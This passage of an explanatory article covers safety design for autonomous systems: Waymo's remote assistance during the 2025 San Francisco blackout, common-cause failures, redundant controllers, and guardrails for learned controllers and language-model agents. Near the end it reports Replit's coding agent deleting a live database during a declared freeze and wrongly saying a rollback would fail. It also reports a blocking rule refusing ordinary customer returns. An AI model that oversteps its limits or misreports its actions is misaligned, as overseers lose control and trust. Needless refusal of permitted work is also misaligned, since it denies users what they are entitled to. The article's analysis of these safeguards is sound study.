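Companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. This safeguard works when the car can detect the problem, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, but it is much weaker when the car requests advice on a question its software can't answer.

### How quickly can a person help?

*Remote assistance* means that people at a distance respond to a vehicle's requests for help, usually without steering it. An assistant might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked truck, and the car decides whether and how to follow the advice. Aurora's assistants can't drive its trucks, but Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

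In the same set of letters to Markey, Waymo says that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars if all the cars are on the road. Half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds" and says that the car usually resolves the question before an answer arrives. The average doesn't show how long the slowest answers take, which matters most when a car is blocking an intersection.

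Waymo did not reveal how often its cars ask for help. Neither did the other six companies that Markey questioned, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies were more open about how long a message takes to travel one way:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | not given |
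| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

The Senate report treats the longer delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies don't drive their cars remotely. For a stopped car waiting for advice, a quarter-second network delay matters much less than the time an assistant takes to become free and understand the scene.

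Studies of drivers inside the car suggest how long it takes to understand a scene. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Even after resuming control, drivers in another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014) by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A remote assistant who answers one question has an easier job than a driver who takes over completely, but starts with no knowledge of what happened before the request. Even two seconds is too long in a traffic emergency, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself.

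### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were out from noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for answers stood still at intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or call them back. It resumed most service the next day.

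Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

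Robotaxis stopped over 1,500 times during the event, an average of nearly two stops for each one in the area, although SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as the number of stalled robotaxis. Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted, so it is unclear from the public figures whether streets were blocked for three minutes or an hour.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In the worst cases, one stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire itself. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy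 to report them.

Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Calls to the hotline had also failed to get an effective response during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times and the mayor had to text the company.

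The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars were still on the streets. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two more cars that first responders had moved, but the city's records contain at least four such incidents.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) initially suspected that phone network problems had cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo's filing instead attributes the delays to the number of requests. Smith had suggested that companies might also handle requests badly once they have too many. For example, some robotaxis were blocking others and needed to be freed first, but a system that treats each car separately can't prioritize them.

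### Why the queue grew so quickly

A simple model shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind within minutes. Suppose there are N cars and c assistants, each request takes an assistant s minutes, and a car drives for z minutes on average between requests. While it waits and gets help, the car stands still for R minutes. The whole cycle takes z + R minutes, so the fleet makes this many requests a minute:

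N / (z + R)

The assistants can answer at most c/s requests a minute. As long as the fleet makes fewer than that, there is almost no wait and R is about equal to s. Once the assistants reach their limit, the wait grows until the stopped cars have reduced the number of new requests to what the assistants can handle. Setting the two rates equal gives:

R = N·s/c − z

The number of cars standing still is the request rate multiplied by R.

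In a hypothetical fleet, 60 assistants serve 800 cars and spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can answer 120 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help after 20 minutes of driving. The fleet makes 39 requests a minute, and about 20 cars are waiting or getting help at any time. Two-thirds of the assistants are free.

During a blackout, each car asks for help after only 4 minutes. The fleet would make 178 requests a minute if nobody had to wait, but the assistants can handle only 120. Each request now takes 800/120 − 4, or about 2.7 minutes, and about 320 cars are stopped at any given time. The cars ask five times as often, but 16 times as many are stopped.

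The same formulas show what would help or make things worse:

| Hypothetical situation | Cars standing still |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 |
| Blackout | 320 |
| Blackout, each request takes 45 seconds | 480 |
| Blackout, 120 assistants instead of 60 | 89 |
| Blackout, 500 cars instead of 800 | 56 |
| Blackout, cars ask after 8 minutes instead of 4 | 47 |

These are averages, and when the assistants are nearly at their limit, requests that happen to arrive close together would add some waiting. The model also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on traffic. If a stopped car blocks another robotaxi, the second one may request help too, which makes the queue longer.

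Companies can easily underestimate this risk if they plan for problems that occur independently. Call centers often use the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait. If A is the average number of requests in progress and there are c assistants, the chance is:

B / (B + Σ Aⁱ/i!), where B = (Aᶜ/c!)·c/(c − A)

The sum runs from i = 0 to c − 1. With an average of 20 requests in progress, as on the ordinary day above, 30 assistants could answer all but about one request in 40 immediately. A company with 60 would seem to have far more than it needs.

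Larger fleets can make the problem worse. When requests for help are independent, their random ups and downs partly cancel out, so a large fleet needs fewer spare assistants per car than a small one. But a blackout affects all the cars in an area at once, so requests rise together, and a large fleet staffed this way has fewer spare assistants per car to handle them.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates that if every US vehicle were automated and needed five minutes of help once per 397 hours of driving, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed help at once, the last vehicle would wait about 35 minutes, even with every operator in the country on duty. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed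 a staffing method for requests that arrive in batches, which fits such events better.

### Asking for help less often

Hiring enough assistants for the worst day would leave most of them idle on all the others. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which makes its cars less likely to request help at a dark traffic signal. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. That alert can only go off once requests are rising, and some signals had been dark for five hours before the December surge. Counting the dark signals that cars detect would have given an earlier warning.

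Each skipped request saves time but removes a check. Let p be the chance of a harmful mistake without help and q the chance with it, H the harm from a mistake, w the wait in minutes, and C the cost of each minute that the car stands still. Asking is worthwhile if:

(p − q)·H > w·C

In the hypothetical blackout, the wait for human help rises from half a minute to 2.7 minutes, so asking has to prevent more than five times as much harm to be worth the delay. Each minute of waiting also does more harm if the car is blocking an ambulance. But a second opinion is more valuable too, because a dark intersection full of confused drivers is more dangerous than usual.

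Waymo's record that day doesn't show how many checks its cars can safely skip. The company says they crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. Even if each crossing were an independent test, the true rate of incidents could be as high as about 1 in 2,300. The total also includes crossings that an assistant had confirmed, so it can't show how the cars would have done without help. A blackout warning could also make a car too ready to treat a working light as dark when glare or a truck hides it.

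Waymo told Markey that its cars may ask for more information even when they can confidently proceed. In a backlog, a company could drop these requests first and prioritize cars that can't move or are blocking others. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a kind of triage for operational problems, but the company did not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

A company can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are overloaded. In the example above, keeping 300 of the 800 cars parked would have prevented almost all the waiting. But the cars need somewhere to go. On the day of the blackout, Waymo had begun returning some to its depots at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

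San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test those plans. A state law passed in 2024 gave companies until July 1, 2026, to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The city already sends companies "avoid the area" notices about emergencies, and it asked Waymo to connect those notices directly to Waymo's software. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative would not commit to doing so.

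## How should the parts be arranged so that they do not fail together?

The San Francisco blackout caused a surge in requests for help and also cut power to some of Waymo's own facilities. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several parts of a system at once, including parts meant to cover for each other. Similarly, if a car's main and backup controllers run on the same computer and it overheats, the car loses both, however well designed the backup is.

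### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose the main controller fails in one hour out of 1,000, and so does the backup. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. But some failures may come from a cause that disables both, such as a power fault. If p is the chance that one part fails in a given hour and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, the chance that both fail is:

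βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two controllers has a 0.001 chance of failing in a given hour (p), and 10% of those failures come from a cause that disables both (β), both fail about once in 10,000 hours. That is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Almost all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so a third controller on the same power supply would hardly help. Cutting the shared failures from 10% to 1% would reduce the joint rate to about once in 90,000 hours.

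A backup can also break without anyone noticing, because the car rarely uses it. If it fails once in 1,000 hours on average and technicians test it every 100 hours, it is out of order about 5% of the time. If the main controller fails equally often, the car would lose it with no working backup about once in 20,000 hours, even with no shared cause. Frequent automatic tests help find a broken backup sooner.

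Some events can disable every copy of a part. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, give lightning strikes and deliberate electromagnetic pulses as examples. Simply locking the brakes in response isn't safe, because the car may lose its grip on the road or be hit from behind.

### Twenty-seven programs with overlapping mistakes

Copies of a program share all its mistakes, so engineers have tried using programs written by separate teams for the same task. The system runs them all and follows the majority. This approach, *N-version programming*, relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

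In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

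The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the one by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people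 make mistakes in the same places.

Following the majority of three programs would still have cut failures at least 19-fold. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

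The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The researchers had concluded only that the method could be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless.

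Testing can't settle how independent two very reliable programs are, because they almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and they find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. But versions from one model, or from models trained on similar text, could reflect the same misconceptions, as the students' versions did.

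### Different sensors and different methods

A safer approach is to make the parts different on purpose. Perception Simplex does this by pairing a neural network with a safety program that finds obstacles using only geometry.

Mobileye has designed two perception systems, one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. It has argued that independent systems need far less testing. Showing that a single system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, but two independent systems would each need only about the square root of that number, or roughly 32,000 hours.

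This argument depends heavily on how independent the two systems are. If just 1% of their failures had a common cause, they would fail together about once in 3 million hours instead of once in a billion. Heavy snow could be such a cause, as could a mistake in a map that both systems use. Testing each system separately for 32,000 hours would probably not reveal a shared failure this rare.

### Sharing a computer safely

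Separate computers with separate power supplies protect best against hardware faults, but they add cost, weight and energy use. Many designers therefore run the safety software and the neural network on one computer and try to isolate them from each other.

Nesti and colleagues used a *hypervisor*, a small program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, to separate the safety software from the neural network. The safety software has its own processor cores, memory and connections to the motors, so it keeps running even if the neural network's side crashes or is taken over by an attacker. A busy neural network can still slow the safety software by crowding the fast cache memory and memory bandwidth they share, so the hypervisor reserves part of both for each side.

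Isolation caused little delay. More than 99% of messages between the two sides made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. But isolation left less computing power for the neural network, because the safety software needed one of the four main cores for the balancing machine and two for the rover. Both sides still depend on the same chip, power supply and hypervisor.

*Jiao* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on a robot control loop that runs 1,000 times a second. Isolation made the intervals between runs much more regular and shortened the longest delays.

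Fixed shares waste computing power when the safety software has little to do. *Mixed-criticality scheduling* lets programs share a processor and takes time away from the less critical ones only when necessary. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022) traces this research to a 2007 paper by Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell Aerospace. Vestal's main observation was that a program's worst-case execution time is an estimate, which engineers make more cautious for more critical programs.

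For example, suppose an emergency-stop program runs every 100 milliseconds. It has never taken more than 10 milliseconds in tests, but safety engineers insist on allowing 40. An object detector on the same processor needs up to 80, and it is impossible to reserve 120 milliseconds out of every 100. A mixed-criticality scheduler plans for 10 and 80, which fit. If the emergency-stop program runs past 10 milliseconds, the scheduler drops the detector and gives the emergency-stop program the time it needs.

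The order in which the programs run also matters. If the detector ran first, the emergency-stop program would start at 80 milliseconds and finish at 120, past its limit of 90. Burns and Davis warn that a system can meet every deadline before and after such a change and still miss one during it. In this example, running the emergency-stop program first solves the problem.

Dropping the detector is acceptable only if the car can stop safely without it. Yano and Azumi therefore rank the emergency stop as the most critical function in a driverless car, followed by normal driving, with logging and displays last. They say the usual combination of ROS 2 and Linux only partially separates these levels, and that nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that separation.

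### Two computers and an emergency stop

The open-source driving system Autoware combines these ideas. In normal driving, it determines the car's position partly by matching lidar scans to a map, and it detects objects with neural networks on a graphics processor. Its emergency stop needs neither the lidar matching nor the neural networks, and it uses *dead reckoning*, which estimates the car's position from its own movement.

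Yano and Azumi describe a version in which the position estimator and parts of the planning and control software have copies on both the main computer and a second one. The copies on the main computer can stop the car if the normal driving software crashes or runs late. The copies on the second computer can do so even if the whole main computer fails.

Dead reckoning becomes less accurate with distance, but an emergency stop is short. A car that brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² travels 37.5 meters. If its estimated heading is wrong by one degree, it ends up about 65 cm to one side, which usually keeps it in its lane. However, the car can't use dead reckoning to detect someone who has just stepped into its path.

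The two computers must also agree on which one is in charge. If the connection between them breaks, each may treat the other as failed, and both may try to steer. *Redundant Autonomous Driving System with Formally Verified Leader Election Algorithm* (Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing the computer in charge, with a mathematical proof that it works correctly under any single failure, including a broken connection. In the paper's experiments, the car also stopped within its lane on curves. The proof doesn't cover two failures at once, which a common cause can produce.

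When Autoware's developers discussed how to add a second computer, the public version of Autoware did not officially support one. They chose to have each computer report how urgent its proposed action is, and to have a separate switch pass on the commands of the computer with the highest priority. The alternative was to put the whole decision in the switch. A simple switch is easier to check, but all commands still pass through it, so it needs to be very reliable or have a duplicate.

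According to Autoware's *Fail-safe* documentation, the car by default makes either a gentle stop or an emergency stop, and pulling over is switched off. The car can change from a gentle stop to an emergency stop but not back. If a response fails, the software records that the car is still unsafe and generally tries another response.

Running a copy of the emergency-stop software on a second computer protects against broken hardware but not against mistakes in the code. If a particular curve crashes the path planner on one computer, it will probably crash the same planner on the other.

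### Voting or checking

Two correct driving programs can disagree. One may pass a parked truck while the other waits behind it, and averaging their plans could cause a collision. With a third program, the system can look for two plans that are similar enough, but all three may differ even when none is faulty.

A checker avoids this problem because it only has to judge whether the main controller's plan is safe, not produce the same plan itself. If it judges the plan unsafe, a fallback takes over. When one of the three parts makes a mistake, the other two can still prevent harm. For example, if the checker wrongly rejects a good plan, the fallback still drives safely.

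*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares one voting design and three checking designs for driverless highway cars. In the main comparison, each complex part fails once in 100,000 hours, and 12.5% of those failures have a common cause. A failed part gives dangerous commands 30% of the time and otherwise goes silent. If no part can choose a safe action, the car follows a stored stopping plan, which works 85% of the time.

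| Design | When a part fails | Result over 35,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete driving systems that vote | Usually keeps driving | Runs longest if correct systems rarely disagree, but least safe if they often do |
| Main controller and fallback, each with its own checker | Can keep driving if only the fallback side fails | Safest |
| Main controller and fallback with one shared checker | Stops after any failure | Second safest overall, but stops early |
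| AD-EYE, in which only the main controller has a checker | Usually stops | Less safe than the other two checking designs |

A design that keeps driving after a failure is more useful, but it has more time to suffer a second failure. The model includes no repairs, and 35,000 hours is four years of nonstop driving. A taxi company that repaired faulty cars every night would greatly reduce this risk, so the design that keeps driving may do better in practice than in the model.

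The share of failures with a common cause didn't change how long the designs lasted relative to each other. When more failures shared a cause, the cars ran longer on average, because each part's total failure rate stayed the same and one event that disabled three parts replaced three separate events. The stored stopping plan mattered more for safety, especially in the two designs that use it most. In the model, this plan has the same chance of success whatever has failed, but a real power fault might also weaken the brakes. The ranking is more informative than the numbers because the failure rates are estimates by Drago and colleagues, two of whom work for the automotive supplier TTTech Auto.

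### One network, a pipeline or a checked driver

Engineers also disagree about how to build the main controller. A *modular pipeline* has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. An *end-to-end* system uses one trained network to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands.

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that a pipeline loses information because each stage passes on only what its designers thought the next one would need. Uber's software lost the record of a woman's movements each time it reclassified her, and a planner that receives only objects and free space gets no information about whether a car is on fire. A network trained as a whole can keep whatever information improves the driving, and more driving data can improve every part at once.

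Supporters of pipelines reply that engineers can test each stage and trace a mistake to its source. A monitor can compare a pipeline's list of objects with radar measurements, but it can't interpret the internal numbers of a large network. Retraining such a network to fix one problem can also change its behavior in unrelated situations.

Zheng and colleagues want explicit boundaries, even though they acknowledge that information can be lost at each one. They propose that when a perception model reports a label such as "pedestrian," it also give its evidence, its uncertainty, how long the result stays valid and the conditions in which it is reliable. The model should also be able to answer "unknown." They would have large general-purpose models help build this description of the scene but not control the vehicle directly. The paper gives reasons for this design but reports no test of it against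 an end-to-end system.

The two approaches overlap. An end-to-end network can also output a list of objects for engineers to inspect, and most stages of a modern pipeline are neural networks. Either can be the main controller, with a separate checker beside it.

Companies describe different designs. Tesla said in its early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single end-to-end network had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city driving. The British company Wayve also bases its system on end-to-end learning. In January 2026, NVIDIA described a system in which an end-to-end model drives while conventional driving software runs alongside it as a safeguard. Waymo describes a large learned model that keeps some explicit information about objects and roads, plus a separate layer in the car that checks the planned path.

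These are the companies' descriptions of their own products. They don't show how often the driver and the checker make the same mistake, which determines the value of a checker. Crash records don't show this either, because they measure the whole service, including the choice of roads, the maps and the remote staff.

Waymo's recalls provide some evidence on this point, since its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026 despite the checking layer. Waymo hasn't said what the checker did then. A checker that can recognize closed lanes must be more complex than one that only prevents collisions, and it is more likely to fail in the same scenes as the driving system. The dispute depends largely on whether a checker can interpret enough of a scene to be useful while remaining simple and independent.

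### How one car's experience reaches the fleet

Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one fault can affect all of them. When Waymo released its new prediction method in August 2025, the school-bus error affected more than 3,000 cars. Shared software also allows one fix to improve every car.

Fixing a fault can take months. Waymo's cars first drove into construction zones in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and the company installed new software between June 16 and 29, 66 to 79 days later. If a hazard occurs once every million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet it about 38 times in 66 days. The fix was incomplete, since cars entered closed lanes again in October.

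A company can restrict where its cars drive much faster than it can change how the cars drive. Waymo, for example, introduced such restrictions on the same day as the flooded-road incident.

The Berkeley group hoped in 2017 that cars would learn in real time how others had just got past an oil spill. Sharing the spill's location is the easier part, because a wrong report only makes a few cars slow down or take a detour unnecessarily. Teaching every car a new way to drive on oil is riskier, because the change might also affect how they drive on wet leaves or fresh asphalt.

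Companies can limit this risk by trying new software on a few cars first, but this takes time. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. A trial with 50 cars would take about 13 days on average to reveal the first error. If 3,800 cars received the update at once, they would make five or six such errors on the first day. A fleet that learned in real time would skip the trial, so a wrong lesson from one car could reach all the others before anyone had checked it.

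## What changes when the AI acts on computer systems?

Unlike an AI system that drives a car, one that manages servers, databases or accounts can usually wait before it acts, try a change on a copy, and reverse the change if something goes wrong. But some software actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending money or publishing a password. Engineers also seldom have a formula, like the one for a car's stopping distance, to calculate in advance when an action becomes dangerous.

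### Reversible and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what a language-model agent has in its working memory from what it has changed in the world. Developers can always remove a mistaken belief by deleting it from the text the model works from. Whether they can undo a change in the world depends on the action. Reading a file changes nothing, and renaming one can be reversed exactly. They can cancel a booked flight, perhaps for a fee, but they can't unsend an email.

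Whether a command is reversible can depend on where it is run. Deleting a file, for example, does little harm if a backup exists. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A shop can easily correct a wrong price until customers start ordering at that price.

Rehearsals can also miss problems. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, has a "dry run" command that tests a change without making it. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (2026) points out that the command checks one object at a time, but the service a customer gets depends on settings in four separate layers. Changes that each pass a dry run can still combine to cut off a customer's guaranteed share of the hardware.

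Doing nothing is usually safe for an AI acting on computer systems, unlike for a car in a fast lane. The exceptions are outages and attacks, when the damage grows by the minute, and computers that control something physical.

### Cooling Google's data centers

In 2016, Google began using an AI system to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centers, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. Google then let the system control the cooling directly, and by August 2018 it was doing so in several data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this worked.

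Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded any action it had low confidence in, then chose the most efficient remaining action that met the operators' safety limits. The AI ran in the cloud, and a local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back to the ordinary on-site rules at any time.

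Compared with its earlier level, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. Google could probably have saved more, because it deliberately limited the AI to a narrow range of settings. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the checks rejected an instruction or the backup took over, so their figures are better evidence of savings than of safety.

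### Learning on cloud servers

Many decisions inside a server can't wait five minutes, or even for a reply from another computer. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 small programs that manage servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and estimated that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server itself. This is close to the continual learning that the Berkeley group wanted, and it has the same drawback, which is that nobody can test the model beforehand, because what it learns depends on what customers run.

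SOL therefore separates the part that learns from the part that acts. Each prediction has an expiration time, and if no fresh one arrives, the acting part takes a safe default action. SOL also requires developers to write checks for bad data, an inaccurate model, and harm to the server or its customers. They must also write a function that stops the program and restores normal settings, so an engineer can shut it down without knowing how it works.

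One of the group's test programs decided every second whether to run a processor faster than normal, which speeds up some work but uses more power. Its default was the normal speed. Another moved less-used data to slower memory, with the aim of keeping at least 80% of memory accesses in the fast part. The researchers deliberately caused faults or hard conditions and compared the results:

| Problem | Without the safeguards | With them |
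|---|---|---|
| Broken model always picks the highest speed, for a program limited by its disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Prediction arrives 30 seconds late, just as the work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| 5% of processor readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Memory use keeps changing abruptly | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

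Accurate readings can still mislead a model. A third program lent idle processor cores to other work and had to return them before the customer needed them. When a customer was using every available core, the readings couldn't show whether the customer would have used more. A model that learned from these readings underestimated demand, and the customer's slowest responses took up to 40% longer. Discarding the readings kept the increase well below 10%.

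These tests ran on a single server, with faults that the safeguards were designed to catch. The default actions were also unusually safe, since running a processor at normal speed or returning borrowed cores only reduces efficiency somewhat.

### Guardrails inside the operating system

Checks on a single learning program can miss harm that several programs cause together. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose guardrails for the whole operating system. Each guardrail pairs a condition that should hold with an action to take if it doesn't, such as logging the problem, replacing the model with an ordinary rule, retraining it, or stopping less important work.

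Saxena and colleagues demonstrated a guardrail on LinnOS, a model that predicts which storage requests will be slow so the system can send them to another drive. Once a second, the guardrail checked how often the model had mistakenly sent a request to a slow drive. When the rate exceeded 5%, the guardrail switched the model off, and the average delay fell. This result comes from one demonstration on one system. They also warn that guardrails can interfere with each other. If fixing one violation causes another, the system may switch back and forth between the two.

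Falling back to ordinary rules isn't always safe, either. ACM SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article about a project to build an operating system around learned policies, describes a robot whose navigation worked until someone started an object-detection program. The hardware was powerful enough for both, but the standard operating system divided its resources badly between them, so the navigation software missed its deadlines and failed. The article also acknowledges that a learned policy's mistakes can be catastrophic and hard to detect, because no person reads each decision as they would a chatbot's answer. In two projects published in 2026, Canopy and Galileo, the team used formal verification during training to steer models away from bad decisions.

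Engineers can also limit a model to options they have checked in advance. In *AKTS* (2026), a language model chooses how the operating system shares out processor time by giving the number of a checked policy. In a test that deliberately selected an empty slot, all 60,217 calls fell back to the standard scheduler and nothing crashed. Limiting the options prevents invalid choices, but the model can still pick a policy that doesn't suit the workload. The policy for quick responses, for instance, kept only 91% of the throughput on batch work.

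*Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* similarly argues that cloud engineers should limit the damage a wrong model can do instead of relying on it to be right. Operators already do some of this. According to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), learned controllers for memory in production typically run alongside rule-based checks and fixed fallbacks.

### Written rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent with command-line access can write almost any instruction, whereas a processor has only a few possible speeds. Developers can still check each of the agent's actions against written rules before it takes effect, much as a shield does for a robot. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing these rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified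 family member, the software asks the user to confirm.

The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. They report that the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and that the rules flagged 333. They also report intercepting over 90% of risky code, which these counts support if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw it had been told to include. After inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

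The rules were also tested on simulated household robots with ten kinds of hazard, including fire and electric shock. With the rules, the robots carried out none of the dangerous tasks, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without them. The share of safe tasks completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to answer a request for confirmation.

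These results mostly concern known dangers, because the researchers wrote the rules for the same kinds of risk that they tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model from 75 examples caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases, but those cases came from the same 25 categories as the examples.

Written rules work best when software can test their conditions exactly. An operating system can check whether a program may open a certain file and get the same answer every time. But deciding whether an email reveals a business secret takes judgment. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that current guardrails use language models for such questions, which makes enforcement less predictable.

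### Blocking what nobody can undo

A simpler rule for unfamiliar situations is to block any action without a known way to reverse it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, had people record how an agent could undo each of its tools' effects. Every step in the undo plan gets a score from 0 (impossible) to 1 (complete), and the plan's score is that of its weakest step:

score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

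The software blocks any action that scores below 0.8. A plan with two steps that score 0.99 and 0.81 would pass, but adding one irreversible step would reduce the plan's score to zero.

The group tested this with six language models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with 150 attempts for each pairing of model and business. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 pairings. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. For gpt-oss-120B, a stronger model, the shop score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The software blocked 150 attempts by that model to return delivered items, although customers often want to return them.

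The gains may come simply from making weak models do less. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Kang and colleagues had no labels showing which blocked actions would have done harm, so they couldn't measure how much harm the method prevented.

Asking the user for confirmation avoids some needless refusals. The group built a version that looked for words of agreement in the user's recent messages and asked for a yes or no if it found none. They withheld its results because their records were inconsistent, and they warn that a simple word search may misread a negative answer. The user might also have said "yes" to an earlier question, not to the action the agent is about to take. A useful request for confirmation would state the action's consequence, such as "this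 will permanently delete 1,200 customer records," and apply only to that action.

### The deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Lemkin's posts on X, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

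The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and no barrier stopped the agent from deleting all the live data. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that controlling an AI system requires a check that can refuse an action, because an instruction to be careful can't stop one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that made the same mistake would delete only a copy. A confirmation step for deletions could also have prevented the loss, and the working backup limited it.

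### Limiting how far a mistake can spread

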